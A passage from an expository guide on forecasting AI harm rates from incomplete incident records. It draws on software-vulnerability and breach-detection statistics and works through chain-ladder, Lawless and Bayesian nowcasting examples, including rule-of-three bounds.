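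The median of 2.6 years is a minimum, because the data leave out flaws that nobody had found by 2005. The researchers fitted a model of how discoveries slow down as flaws run out, and estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws. If that estimate is right, the first version contained about 129 flaws (87 ÷ 0.676), and the median rises to between four and four and a half years after the release, when the 65th flaw was found.

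Reports of original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The model can't distinguish whether fewer flaws remained or fewer people were looking for them, because vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched or for how long. The next version of the software added security features, which probably attracted more scrutiny. That may explain why it had 33 reported flaws per million lines of new code, compared with 8.6 for the original code. Similarly, a closely watched AI product could look more dangerous than an obscure one because more people are looking for its flaws.

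A much larger study, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), examined 5,914 flaws in 11 open-source projects, including Firefox and the core of Linux. The flaws came from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. The median time from the change that introduced a flaw to the change that fixed it was 1,078 days, or about three years, and the mean was 1,501 days. Project averages ranged from 758 days for Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, to 3,169 days for Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic.

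The researchers knew which change had introduced the flaw in only 1,171 cases, and estimated the other dates from each project's history. When they tested the method on the known cases, it overestimated how long flaws had lasted by 117 days on average, with a standard deviation of 933 days. An estimate for one flaw can therefore be wrong by two years, but most of the error cancels out when many flaws are averaged. Errors in vague onset dates for AI harms could also cancel out if some dates are too early and others too late. Errors in "since at least" dates would not, because those dates can be too late but not too early.

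An exponential curve fits the lifetimes well up to about 5,000 days. With u in days, the share of flaws fixed within time u is:

- F(u) = 1 − e^(−u/1,501)

On this curve, developers fix 22% of flaws within one year, 39% within two, 70% within five and 91% within ten. Flaws that nobody has found yet are missing here too.

The average age of the flaws fixed each year rose by about 43 days a year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that the code is getting older while programmers introduce flaws as fast as ever. They favor this over the more encouraging possibility, that programmers now introduce fewer flaws and mostly old ones remain, because the lifetimes of flaws stayed exponentially distributed. Right truncation probably contributes too, since nobody can find a ten-year-old flaw in a five-year-old project. The average age of discovered AI faults could likewise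 rise for years simply because AI systems have been around for longer.

### Flaws that someone knows about

A flaw can also stay out of the public record after someone has found it. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, obtained the records of a private research group they call BUSBY. The records cover more than 200 exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw, from 2002 to 2016. All of them relied on flaws that had no published fix from the software's maker when the group found them.

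On average, the flaws stayed unknown to the public for 6.9 years after the group found them. About a quarter became known within a year and a half, and another quarter took more than nine and a half years. These figures exclude the time each flaw had already spent in the code before the group found it. None of the characteristics the researchers tested, such as the type of flaw or the platform it affected, predicted which flaws would become public early.

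The group knew about flaws that were still secret, so Ablon and Bogart had censored data and could use the Kaplan–Meier method from the drug studies. The 6.9-year figure comes from an exponential curve fitted to 127 exploits. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection is small and possibly unusual. The group also had reasons to keep quiet, while the security firm Exodus Intelligence adopted a policy of disclosing flaws 90 days after telling the software's maker. The figure therefore helps show how long a secret can last, but it is a poor estimate for companies that intend to publish.

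Some flaws never became public. Programmers removed 21 of them while revising the code for other reasons, and another 13 were in products that their makers no longer maintained. Before the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, OpenBSD's developers had also fixed many flaws without reporting them. AI faults may disappear without being recorded more often, because companies replace models quickly, whereas 61% of OpenBSD's code was still unchanged after seven and a half years. That would lower π, the share of AI harms that ever enter the record.

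### How long intruders go unnoticed

Security firms call the time between a break-in and its detection "dwell time", the closest of these measures to a detection lag. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. It was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who use false identities to get jobs inside companies. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that victims who detected the intrusion themselves took about nine days, while those who heard of it from outsiders had a median of 25.

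IBM's figures are far higher. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives IBM's average as 247 days, with 183 to identify the breach and 64 to contain it. Only the 183 days are relevant to detection. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* says the total rose 2.5% from a year earlier, after five years of improvement.

The 14-day and 183-day figures differ partly because one is a median and the other a mean, a difference that was also large for autonomous-vehicle incidents. The samples differ too. Google-owned Mandiant uses intrusions that its own consultants investigated. IBM's figure is based on 3,558 interviews that the Ponemon Institute conducted about breaches at 602 organisations, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026). Mandiant and IBM both sell security products or services, so they benefit when slow detection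 looks common and expensive. Neither sample can include intrusions that nobody noticed, and neither figure covers the time between detection and public disclosure.

Missing logs can also make an intrusion look shorter than it was. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program, lasted 393 days on average, but many organizations keep logs for only 90 days. Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that victims then can't tell how the intruder got in. Investigators may also date the break-in to the oldest surviving trace, which could be months too late. Similarly, if an AI company deletes its conversation logs after 90 days, a lookback review could not find any harm older than that.

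### When a median falls because the cases changed

Mandiant's median dwell time has fallen greatly since its first report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Attacker Dwell Time Drops to Just 24 Days* (2021) gives the earliest figure in the table, and SecurityWeek gives the figures for 2014 to 2021.

| Year | Median dwell time (days) |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 |
| 2014 | 205 |
| 2018 | 78 |
| 2019 | 56 |
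| 2020 | 24 |
| 2021 | 21 |
| 2024 | 11 |
| 2025 | 14 |

The roughly 30-fold fall in dwell time may partly reflect the spread of ransomware over this period, not just faster detection by companies. Ransomware attackers typically lock a victim's files and demand payment, so they have to make themselves known. In 2025, 44% of the ransomware victims in Mandiant's cases first learned of the intrusion from the attackers. Dwell time in such cases may not measure how well the victim was watching, since it depends on how soon the attackers chose to demand payment.

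An invented example shows how much this can matter. In year 1 there are 90 quiet intrusions, spread evenly in length between 0 and 200 days, and 10 ransomware attacks that last five days each. The median for all 100 is 89 days. In year 2 the number and lengths of the quiet intrusions are the same, but there are 60 five-day ransomware attacks, and the median falls to 33 days.

The same thing happened to some extent in 2020, when the median fell from 56 days to 24. Ransomware grew from 14% to 25% of Mandiant's investigations that year. Dark Reading's *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate* (2021) reports a median of five days for ransomware and 45 for everything else. Forecasters can estimate the effect of the mix by holding each group's speed fixed and changing only its share. In 2020, 78% of ransomware intrusions and 44% of the others lasted 30 days or less, so if w is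 the share of ransomware:

- share lasting 30 days or less = w × 78% + (1 − w) × 44%

The result is 52.5% with the 2020 ransomware share of 25%, and 48.8% with the 2019 share of 14%. The 2019 share would put the median slightly above 30 days. The growth of ransomware therefore moved the median from a little over 30 days to 24, and most of the fall from 56 needs another explanation. Companies may have become faster at finding one or both kinds of intruder, or Mandiant's other cases may have changed in ways that these two groups don't capture.

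In 2025 the mix shifted the other way, with espionage groups doubling from 8% to 16% of the attacker groups Mandiant observed. Mandiant attributes the increase in the median from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and the North Korean workers, so the increase is weak evidence that defenders became slower.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found a similar effect in their data on flaws. Across all 11 projects, some types of flaw seemed to last longer than others because they were more common in projects where flaws of every type last a long time. Within Linux, Chromium and Firefox, the researchers found no significant difference between types.

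The median delay for AI incidents could mislead in the same way, because it will fall if deepfakes become a larger share of incidents. A forecaster who wants to know whether discovery is getting faster should compare delays over time within each type of incident, such as deepfakes or scoring tools.

### Forecasts of published vulnerabilities

The closest precedent for forecasting AI incidents is the yearly forecast by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which predicts how many flaws will be added to the CVE list. FIRST does not estimate how many flaws exist. This makes the forecast easy to check, because a flaw counts on the day it is published, however old it is.

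Computer Weekly reported that the top of FIRST's predicted range for 2025 was 50,000. The actual number was 48,185, just within that range.

SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) gives a much wider forecast for 2026, with a median of 59,427 CVEs and a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673. FIRST (2026) says it designed its new model to describe the range of possible outcomes as well as predict a single number. The model also allows for a change in how organisations published CVEs in 2017 and 2018. Its intervals extend further upwards than downwards, but they are even in relative terms, since the lower limit is about half the median and the upper limit about twice the median. FIRST had a large public record and was forecasting less than a year ahead. AI incidents have a shorter record and less consistent dates, so a forecast that gives a narrower range for them needs a good justification.

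*CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) compares the 2026 forecast, which Gamblin co-wrote, with the counts from January to April. It reports 6,420 more CVEs than predicted, an excess of 46%, and raises the full-year forecast to 65,632. But it gives the original forecast as 43,757, while FIRST announced a median of 59,427 in February, which makes the forecast harder to check than it should be.

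Whether the forecast did badly or well depends on the baseline. Gamblin's numbers imply that organisations published about 20,300 CVEs in those four months. If publications were spread evenly over the year, the announced median of 59,427 would correspond to about 19,800 in four months, so the excess was only about 2%. The revised total of 65,632 is also well inside the original interval.

### What happened to the counts in 2026

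By 2026, AI tools could search large amounts of old code for flaws. The number of flaws published in the first half of that year was nearly 50% higher than in the same months of 2025, according to Trend Micro's *Making Sense of the Vulnpocalypse* (2026). The full-year total had already grown by about a fifth between 2024 and 2025.

Neither FIRST nor Gamblin thinks that software suddenly became less secure. Éireann Leverett, who leads FIRST's forecasting team, told SecurityBrief US (2026) that "our collective ability to find flaws has been structurally transformed". Gamblin traces almost all of the excess over his forecast to two organisations that had greatly expanded their work. They may have used AI to find more flaws, or started to publish flaws that previously went unlisted. Readers can't tell from the total how much of the rise came from AI. The AI Incident Database's count could also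 jump because one person's work changed, since a single editor added more than half of its incidents.

The additional flaws also seem less serious on average. Trend Micro reports that the share rated critical roughly halved as the total grew. If the share halved while the total rose by 50%, the number of critical flaws would fall by a quarter (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). Forecasters of AI harm should therefore count severe incidents separately, especially when people start searching harder for incidents.

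The publication counts also don't show whether the newly published flaws are old ones. Researchers would have to determine when each flaw entered the code. If AI tools are clearing out old flaws, the average age at discovery should first jump, then fall as the tools start to catch new flaws early. Publications could then decline even if programmers kept making as many mistakes as before.

Alexopoulos and colleagues checked whether this pattern followed an earlier advance in automated searching for flaws. From about 2016, many open-source projects adopted modern fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it fails. Fuzzers are best at finding errors in how a program handles memory, so the researchers compared memory flaws in Linux with its other flaws. The two groups followed the same trend, with no jump and no later fall. AI tools may well have a larger effect,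 but a forecaster should check the ages of the flaws before assuming that a surge consists of old flaws.

### From code to training data

A flaw in a training dataset, like a flaw in code, can stay hidden for years and spread when developers reuse the material. The abuse images in LAION-5B were found 17 to 21 months after the dataset's release. On the curve for open-source software, developers fix only 29% to 34% of flaws within that time. The LAION-5B discovery was therefore fairly fast by software standards, although a single case can't show whether flaws in datasets are generally found faster.

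The range between projects is more useful to a forecaster than the overall average. Suppose ten open datasets from early 2024 each contain a serious flaw that someone will eventually find. After three years, people will have found about eight of the flaws if discovery is as fast as in Chromium, but only about three if it is as slow as in Tcpdump. Both scenarios are reasonable until researchers have dated more flaws in datasets. For closed datasets, which outsiders can't search, even the slower scenario may be too optimistic.

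These lifetimes run from when a flaw enters the code to when someone discovers it. They are a poor substitute for the detection lag, because a security flaw can be harmless for years until an attacker learns of it. Attackers now often learn of flaws early. Help Net Security reports that in 2018 they first exploited a flaw an average of 63 days after a fix became available, but in 2025 about seven days before. A skewed training set can cause harm without an attacker on the first day anyone uses the model, so the whole period from release to discovery may be detection lag.

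Mandiant's 122-day figure fits a different group of AI harms, in which someone is trying to stay hidden, such as a person who uses a deepfake to get a remote job under a false name. The figure would be a poor choice for a biased hiring tool. That kind of harm can continue for years without anyone hiding it, because no one is looking for it.

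## Correcting recent counts for reports still to come

A forecaster who knows how long earlier incidents took to reach a database can estimate how many recent ones have yet to be added. Statisticians call this estimate a nowcast because it concerns what has already happened. It covers only incidents that will eventually be added, so harms that never reach the database need a separate correction.

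### Building the reporting table

The forecaster needs to know when each harm began and when the database first listed it. The listing date is easy to lose. ACLED, a hand-compiled database of armed conflict, gives each event a timestamp but overwrites it whenever anyone edits the event. For *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026), Razakason, Racek and colleagues therefore downloaded a copy every Sunday for 11 months and noted which copy first included each event. The copy from 30 June 2024 listed 445 events in Africa for the week of 17 June, and the December copy listed 870 for the same week.

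With a copy of an AI incident database from the end of each quarter, a forecaster can sort the incidents by the quarter in which the harm began and the number of quarters until they were on record. Here is an invented example:

| Quarter of onset | New reports in the same quarter | 1 quarter later | 2 quarters later | 3 quarters later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 12 | 8 | 80 |
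| 2 | 50 | 25 | 15 | – | 90 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | – | – | 90 |
| 4 | 72 | – | – | – | 72 |

Each dash stands for reports that have not arrived yet. The known numbers form a triangle, which insurers call a run-off triangle and epidemiologists call a reporting triangle. Counts of reports that arrived in the same calendar quarter lie on a diagonal, so the newest counts are 8, 15, 30 and 72.

Judging by the totals so far, harm levelled off in quarter 3 and then fell by a fifth.

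### The chain-ladder method

The standard way to fill in the dashes is the chain-ladder method. It starts by asking how much the running total for a quarter usually grows from one delay to the next. For quarter 1, the running totals are 40, 60, 72 and 80. For quarter 2 they are 50, 75 and 90, and for quarter 3 they are 60 and 90. Each growth factor uses only the quarters old enough to have both totals:

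- from the same quarter to 1 quarter later: (60 + 75 + 90) ÷ (40 + 50 + 60) = 225 ÷ 150 = 1.5
- from 1 to 2 quarters later: (72 + 90) ÷ (60 + 75) = 162 ÷ 135 = 1.2
- from 2 to 3 quarters later: 80 ÷ 72 = 1.11

The forecaster then multiplies each total by all the factors it has not yet been through.

| Quarter of onset | Total so far | Multiply by | Share already on record | Estimated final total |
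|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1 | 100% | 80 |
| 2 | 90 | 1.11 | 90% | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 1.2 × 1.11 = 1.33 | 75% | 120 |
| 4 | 72 | 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.11 = 2 | 50% | 144 |

The apparent fall was a rise of 25% in quarter 2 and 20% in each quarter after that.

The chain ladder compares each total only with earlier totals for the same quarters, which avoids an error caused by right truncation. Of all 332 reports in the table, 222 (67%) arrived in the quarter of onset. Using that share to estimate the final total for quarter 4 gives 72 ÷ 0.67, or about 108, which is too low. The 332 reports include quarter 4's 72 fast reports but not its slow ones, which have yet to arrive, so the 67% is too high.

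### From insurance claims to AIDS cases

Insurers have to set aside money for accidents that have happened but that nobody has claimed for yet, which they call "incurred but not reported" claims. By 1993, the chain ladder was probably the most popular way to estimate these claims. *Distribution-Free Calculation of the Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (Mack, 1993) added a formula for the likely size of the error in its estimates.

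Epidemiologists faced the same problem with AIDS. In 1989 Kalbfleisch and Lawless analysed cases contracted through blood transfusions. Their data included only patients who had already become ill, so recent infections appeared only if the illness had developed quickly. In 1994 Lawless published a general method for events that have occurred but are not yet reported. Höhle and an der Heiden's *Bayesian Nowcasting during the STEC O104:H4 Outbreak in Germany, 2011* describes this method in detail.

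Lawless's method starts from the longest delay and works backwards. At each step, it takes the reports that arrived within a certain delay and asks what share of them arrived at exactly that delay. In the example, 8 of the 80 reports that arrived within three quarters took all three, or 10%. The shares for two quarters and one quarter are 27 of 162 (one sixth) and 75 of 225 (one third). The delay distribution F follows by removing one share at a time:

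- on record within 2 quarters: 1 − 1/10 = 90%
- within 1 quarter: 90% × (1 − 1/6) = 75%
- in the quarter of onset: 75% × (1 − 1/3) = 50%

These are the same shares as in the chain-ladder table. Dividing the total so far by F gives the same final totals too.

### How wrong the estimate could be

The estimate of 144 for quarter 4 consists of 72 known reports and 72 predicted ones. Even if 72 is the right number of further reports to expect, the actual number will vary by chance. If incidents reach the record independently of one another, that number would fall between about 56 and 89 in 95% of cases, for a final total of about 128 to 161. The true uncertainty is larger because the growth factors are also estimates, and the last one is based on a single quarter.

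Mack's formula accounts for both kinds of error, based on how much the growth from one delay to the next has varied between periods. In the invented example, the running total grew by exactly half in all three quarters with a second entry, so the formula would give an error of zero. Real data vary more. In one of Mack's two insurance examples, the standard error for the newest year was 29% of the amount still to come. In the other, which had more erratic data, it was 133%, which would be an error of 96 on the 72 predicted reports.

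Mack warns that the formula leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong or that the future will not resemble the past. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026) shows how much that can matter by comparing chain-ladder estimates with what insurers eventually had to pay. The estimate was 5% too low for accident insurance, well within the expected error, but 27% too low for liability insurance, more than twice the standard error.

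Forecasters can measure the error more directly by repeating the calculation for past dates. They take an old copy of the database, estimate the final totals from that copy alone, and compare the estimates with later counts. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, made this a standard procedure for the chain ladder and tested it on German COVID-19 hospital admissions. Ranges meant to include the true number 95% of the time did so 96% of the time, and those meant to include it 50% of the time did so 55% of the time. For norovirus in England, the 90% ranges were also accurate, but the 50% ranges were too wide and included the true number 69% of the time.

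Suppose a forecaster has tested the method on eight past quarters, and the reports that arrived later were 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.7 times the predicted number. Multiplying the 72 predicted reports by the lowest and highest of these ratios gives 43 to 122, and adding the 72 known reports gives a final total of 115 to 194. If the new ratio is equally likely to take any rank among the nine, the final total has a 7 in 9 chance (78%) of falling inside that range. The estimate for quarter 3 is 120, near the bottom of the range, so harm probably rose in quarter 4 but may not have.

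Three rules keep such a test fair:

- Estimate the growth factors from the old copy alone, since today's factors include information that nobody had then.
- Compare every estimate with a count made equally long afterwards. Otherwise, older estimates will look worse because more late reports have come in since.
- Compare the corrected count with simpler alternatives, such as the uncorrected count or the previous period's total. In the norovirus data, repeating the previous week's numbers gave an error score 2.3 times that of the chain ladder.

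Testing can also reveal programming errors. Johnson and colleagues found one in an earlier version of the method when they checked their own software against it. Correcting the error improved the national error score by 12%.

The main obstacle for AI incidents is the amount of history required. Testing a four-column table eight times takes at least 14 quarterly copies. Johnson and colleagues by default use data covering three times the longest delay, which would be nine years for a table that allows delays of up to three. Forecasters of AI harm will usually have to accept a shorter table or fewer tests.

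### Small counts and Bayesian nowcasts

The chain ladder multiplies the recorded count, so if a quarter has no recorded incidents yet, the estimated final total is zero, however many reports usually arrive late. A single report can also change the estimate too much. Abraham and colleagues multiplied the deepfake count for the most recent month by up to five, and with a multiplier of five, one extra report adds five incidents to the estimate.

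A Bayesian nowcast combines the recorded count with a prior expectation of how many incidents a period usually has. The simplest version in Höhle and an der Heiden's paper can be written in one line. Let n be the number on record and q the share that should be on record by now. Suppose that earlier evidence is worth a incidents seen over b complete quarters. The expected number still to come is then:

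- (1 − q) × (a + n) ÷ (b + q)

Suppose that a = 4 and b = 1, so the forecaster expects about four incidents a quarter but isn't certain, and that half should be on record by now. The two methods then give these final totals:

| On record so far | Chain ladder | Bayesian nowcast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 4 ÷ 1.5 = 1.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 + 0.5 × 6 ÷ 1.5 = 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 + 0.5 × 9 ÷ 1.5 = 8 |

The Bayesian estimate changes less in response to a few reports. It also gives a probability for every possible total, and those probabilities can account for uncertainty about q. But the estimate depends on the prior. A forecaster who expected ten incidents a quarter would get higher totals from the same record, so the forecast should state the prior and show the result for at least one other prior.

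Höhle and an der Heiden compared several methods on a 2011 *E. coli* outbreak in Germany, when health officials needed daily counts of patients hospitalized with a dangerous kidney complication. Lawless's method had an average error score of 15.2, while the three Bayesian versions scored between 1.4 and 1.8 (lower is better), partly because Lawless's method treated zero recorded cases as meaning there were certainly none.

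More elaborate versions link neighbouring periods. McGough, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing*, argue that this suits infectious diseases because today's cases cause tomorrow's. AI harms usually don't spread from victim to victim, so there is less reason to link periods. The German outbreak may be a closer comparison. People caught the infection mainly from contaminated sprouts, and the number of cases depended on where the sprouts were sold and when people stopped eating them. Höhle and an der Heiden therefore assumed only that the numbers changed fairly smoothly. Even that assumption could be wrong for an AI product that reaches millions of people in a day.

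### Delays longer than the table

The worked example treats quarter 1 as complete after three quarters. If later reports raise its total by 10%, to 88, the other three estimates also need to rise by 10%. The growth rates stay the same because every quarter is short by the same proportion. Mack's *The Standard Error of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* shows how to add a "tail factor" for these late reports, which would be 1.1 here. This factor can't be calculated from the table, so it has to come from older data or from a similar kind of harm. On the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to autonomous-vehicle incidents, 88% are public within a year, which suggests a tail factor of about 1 ÷ 0.88, or 1.14, for a table that tracks reports for one year.

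*Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* suggests using the delay within which 95% of known cases arrived as a guide to where the table should end, but ultimately relying on knowledge of the reporting system. This caution matters especially for AI, because known delays underestimate true delays while slow cases are still unreported. Abraham and colleagues used the 95% rule to limit their correction to the last six months for vehicles and four months for deepfakes, so it omits any older incidents that have yet to be reported.

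Very late reports can also arrive all at once. In the conflict database, about 84% of events were recorded after 20 weeks but only about 90% after 100 weeks, largely because staff sometimes uploaded old events in bulk. On one day in January 2025, they added 3,901 old events in South Sudan from a single source. In the worked example, an upload of 40 extra cases from quarter 1 would raise the last growth factor from 1.11 to 1.67 and the estimate for quarter 4 from 144 to 216. Razakason and colleagues removed the largest uploads before studying the delays. A forecaster who does the same should say that the nowcast covers only ordinary reporting and that another bulk upload could raise the count.

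### Delays that change

Suppose the database hires another editor in quarter 4 and lists 75% of new incidents immediately instead of 50%. The 72 reports then imply a final total of 96 (72 ÷ 0.75), which is 20% less harm than in quarter 3. The chain ladder still assumes 50%, so it shows a 20% rise. Readers can't detect the mistake from the table alone, because quarter 4 has only one entry and either more harm or faster editing could produce 72 early reports.

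Older quarters can provide a clue if the new editor also works through their cases, because growth along the newest diagonal would then be unusually high in several rows at once. *Measuring the Variability of Chain Ladder Reserve Estimates* (1997) includes a formal test for such calendar-year effects, but with only a few rows, asking the editors what changed is more useful.

On 23 May 2011, during the *E. coli* outbreak, the authorities shortened the reporting delay by asking local health offices to pass on suspected cases directly, without the usual quality checks. After that, for the most recent days, a nowcast that ignored truncation did better than one that corrected for it with a fixed delay distribution. Ignoring truncation makes reporting look faster than it is, which partly offset the error of not accounting for the faster reporting. A model that included the 23 May change performed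 best overall, although it did poorly in the first days, when there were few cases to fit it to.

If nobody knows when the delay changed, the forecaster can estimate the delay from recent data only, as *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) does. However, a shorter history makes the growth factors less precise. In the German COVID-19 data, halving the history made the error score 8% worse and doubling it made the score 6% better. In the norovirus data, versions that used older reports to treat each weekday separately did worse, apparently because the delays had shifted. The forecaster can best judge whether imprecision or outdated delays are the greater problem for a given database by testing on old copies of it.

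The average delay can also change when the mix of cases changes. In the conflict data, protests and events with many deaths reached the database faster than other events, and delays differed greatly between countries. In AI data, a rise in the share of quickly reported deepfakes would make the chain ladder overestimate recent totals. Using a separate table for each type of harm avoids this problem but leaves fewer incidents in each table. Even so, a group's own sparse data can give better estimates than combined data. When Johnson and colleagues applied national delays to COVID-19 patients under five, whose cases were reported faster than average, the error score was 2.3 times as high as with that group's own data.

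### Revised dates and merged incidents

Editors sometimes correct an incident's date after listing it. An incident first filed under the date of a news article in quarter 3 may turn out to have begun in quarter 1. The forecaster should then move it from the quarter 3 row of the table to the quarter 1 row and count it there as a late report. If the forecaster only adds new incidents and never updates old ones, the incident stays in quarter 3 and makes that quarter look worse than it was.

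Rebuilding the running totals from each copy of the database solves the bookkeeping problem. A total can then fall from one copy to the next, which gives a growth factor below 1. The chain ladder can use such a factor, but models that treat every entry as a count of new reports can't handle a falling total. Johnson and colleagues say that both simple and complex nowcasting methods still need work to deal with downward revisions.

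Counts can also change when editors regroup events, even with no new harm or new date. Mengesha and colleagues note that both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor sometimes combine related events in one entry. If an editor splits one entry into five incidents, the table will have four extra incidents that look like late reports. A forecaster should apply the same definition of an incident to every copy of the database.

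Incidents without an onset date can't go into the table. In the *E. coli* outbreak, 80% of confirmed patients with the kidney complication had a known date of hospital admission. A little under half of AI incidents have a reported start, so a nowcast of dated incidents may cover only the minority that are easiest to date.

### A test against California's collision reports

California's mandatory reports make it possible to compare a media-based AI database with a fuller record. Abraham and colleagues counted autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database for each month from January 2019 to February 2025 and compared them with the collisions that companies had reported to the state. (The paper describes this period as 85 months, but it contains 74.)

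The two series had a correlation of 0.123, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The researchers then shifted one series against the other by up to six months in either direction. The correlation was highest, at 0.199, with the database two months behind the state, but it was still not statistically significant.

They also sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion", separately for each source. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, Cohen's kappa is (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7), or 0.062.

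Abraham and colleagues are probably right that reporting delay is not the main reason for the mismatch, but the shifted comparison is weak evidence for it. It moves every incident by the same number of months, while real delays ranged from days to years. The paper also appears to count these incidents by the date they happened, so late reports would leave some months incomplete rather than shift the whole series. A stronger reason is that their delay correction affects only the last six months, and even a perfect correction of those months could do little to improve a correlation over more than six years.

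For the same reason, the comparison is a poor test of nowcasting. It mainly tests whether the number of incidents in the news follows the number of collisions. A weak correlation is also likely because the counts are small, with at most four incidents a month in the database and none in more than half of the months. Suppose that collisions average 10 a month with a standard deviation of 5, and that each has an 8% chance of entering the database, without delay. The database would be an unbiased sample, yet the expected correlation would be only about 0.42. With a standard deviation of 3, it would be about 0.27. Small counts could therefore explain much of the gap between 0.123 and 1, though perhaps not all of it.

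The phase comparison has a similar problem. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put them in a phase called "no evidenced occurrence". No month in the state's data fell into that phase, so none of the 46 could match. Among the other 39 months, 13 matched, compared with about eight expected by chance. Agreement is still poor, but the kappa of 0.062 partly reflects how the researchers defined the phases.

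The sources also cover different events. The state's reports include minor collisions involving vehicles that companies are testing in California. The database includes incidents elsewhere, crashes of Teslas under human supervision, and cases that weren't collisions. Even with complete reporting, the two counts would probably not rise and fall together exactly.

After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The AI Incident Database did not show this fall. Its average level of vehicle incidents was slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, though the rise was not statistically significant, and the researchers attribute it to a surge in media coverage. Scaling up the recent counts would not have revealed the fall, because a nowcast estimates how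 many incidents the database will eventually contain, and the database never included most of Cruise's collisions.

A better test would use only the California collisions in the database and match each to its state report. The matched cases would show how long each collision took to reach the database, so researchers could build a reporting table and check its estimates. The unmatched state reports would show which collisions the database still lacked. Most of those still missing after a few years would probably be ones that no delay correction could recover.

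## Estimating base rates from an incomplete record

To turn a nowcast into a rate of harm, a forecaster must also allow for harms that never reach the database, then divide by the amount of use. It is simplest to apply both corrections to the use:

- effective exposure = π × Σ e × F(age)
- estimated rate = harms on record ÷ effective exposure

Here π is the share of harms that are ever recorded, e is the exposure in each past period, F(age) is the share of that period's eventually recorded harms already on record, and Σ is the sum over all past periods. Effective exposure is thus the amount of use whose harms would already be visible.

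Suppose that companies used a type of hiring tool for 100 system-years in year 1, 200 in year 2 and 400 in year 3, where a system-year is one tool in use for one year. A database lists six harms. Dividing by all 700 system-years gives a rate of 0.86% a year. With the same delays as in the earlier example of yearly doubling, 91%, 77% and 37% of the harms from years 1, 2 and 3 are visible by now. Multiplying each year's system-years by its share gives an effective exposure of 91 + 154 + 147 = 392 system-years, which raises the rate to 1.5%. If only half of all harms ever enter the record, the effective exposure falls to 196 system-years and the rate rises to 3.1%.

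### No recorded harm in 700 system-years

Even if the database lists no harm from these tools, a forecaster can work out how high the rate of harm could be before an empty record would be surprising.

If harms occur independently at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in an exposure of E is e^(−rE), which falls to 5% when rE is about 3. So when no harms have been seen, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 ÷ E, which statisticians call the rule of three.

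| Assumption | Effective exposure (system-years) | Upper limit on the yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every harm is already on record | 700 | 0.43% |
| Some reports are still to come | 392 | 0.77% |
| Reports are still to come, and half of all harms never enter the record | 196 | 1.5% |

The same empty record allows a rate more than three times as high once the forecaster corrects for late and missing reports.

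Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5% if the true rate were above the limit. A 95% probability that the rate is below the limit is a different claim, which would require a prior.

The rule also assumes a constant rate, although developers often update their systems. If the vendor replaced the hiring model at the start of year 3, only that year's use is evidence about the current version. That year's effective exposure is 147 system-years, which raises the limit to 2.0% even if every harm eventually enters the record.

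Independence is just as doubtful if all the tools run on one vendor's model, because a shared fault could stay hidden in all of them. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that assuming independence can make a failure-free record look far too reassuring.

### How much the prior matters

A forecaster who knows something about similar tools can combine that knowledge with the empty record. The gamma–Poisson model does this in the same way as the Bayesian nowcast, with a prior worth a harms in b system-years. With n harms now on record, the estimated rate is:

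- (a + n) ÷ (b + effective exposure)

Two forecasters could look at the same empty record but start from different rates, one harm in 50 system-years (2% a year) for the first and one in 500 (0.2%) for the second.

| Effective exposure (system-years) | Estimate with the 2% prior | Estimate with the 0.2% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0, before any use | 2.0% | 0.20% |
| 18, at the end of year 1 with π = 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.19% |
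| 196, at the end of year 3 with π = 0.5 | 0.41% | 0.14% |
| 392, at the end of year 3 with π = 1 | 0.23% | 0.11% |
| 700, with no correction | 0.13% | 0.08% |

At the end of year 1, companies have used the tools for 100 system-years, but so little of that exposure has matured that the forecasters still disagree almost as much as they did at the start. The weight of the prior is b ÷ (b + effective exposure). For the 2% prior, it is 73% at the end of year 1 and 11% at the end of year 3 if π is 1.

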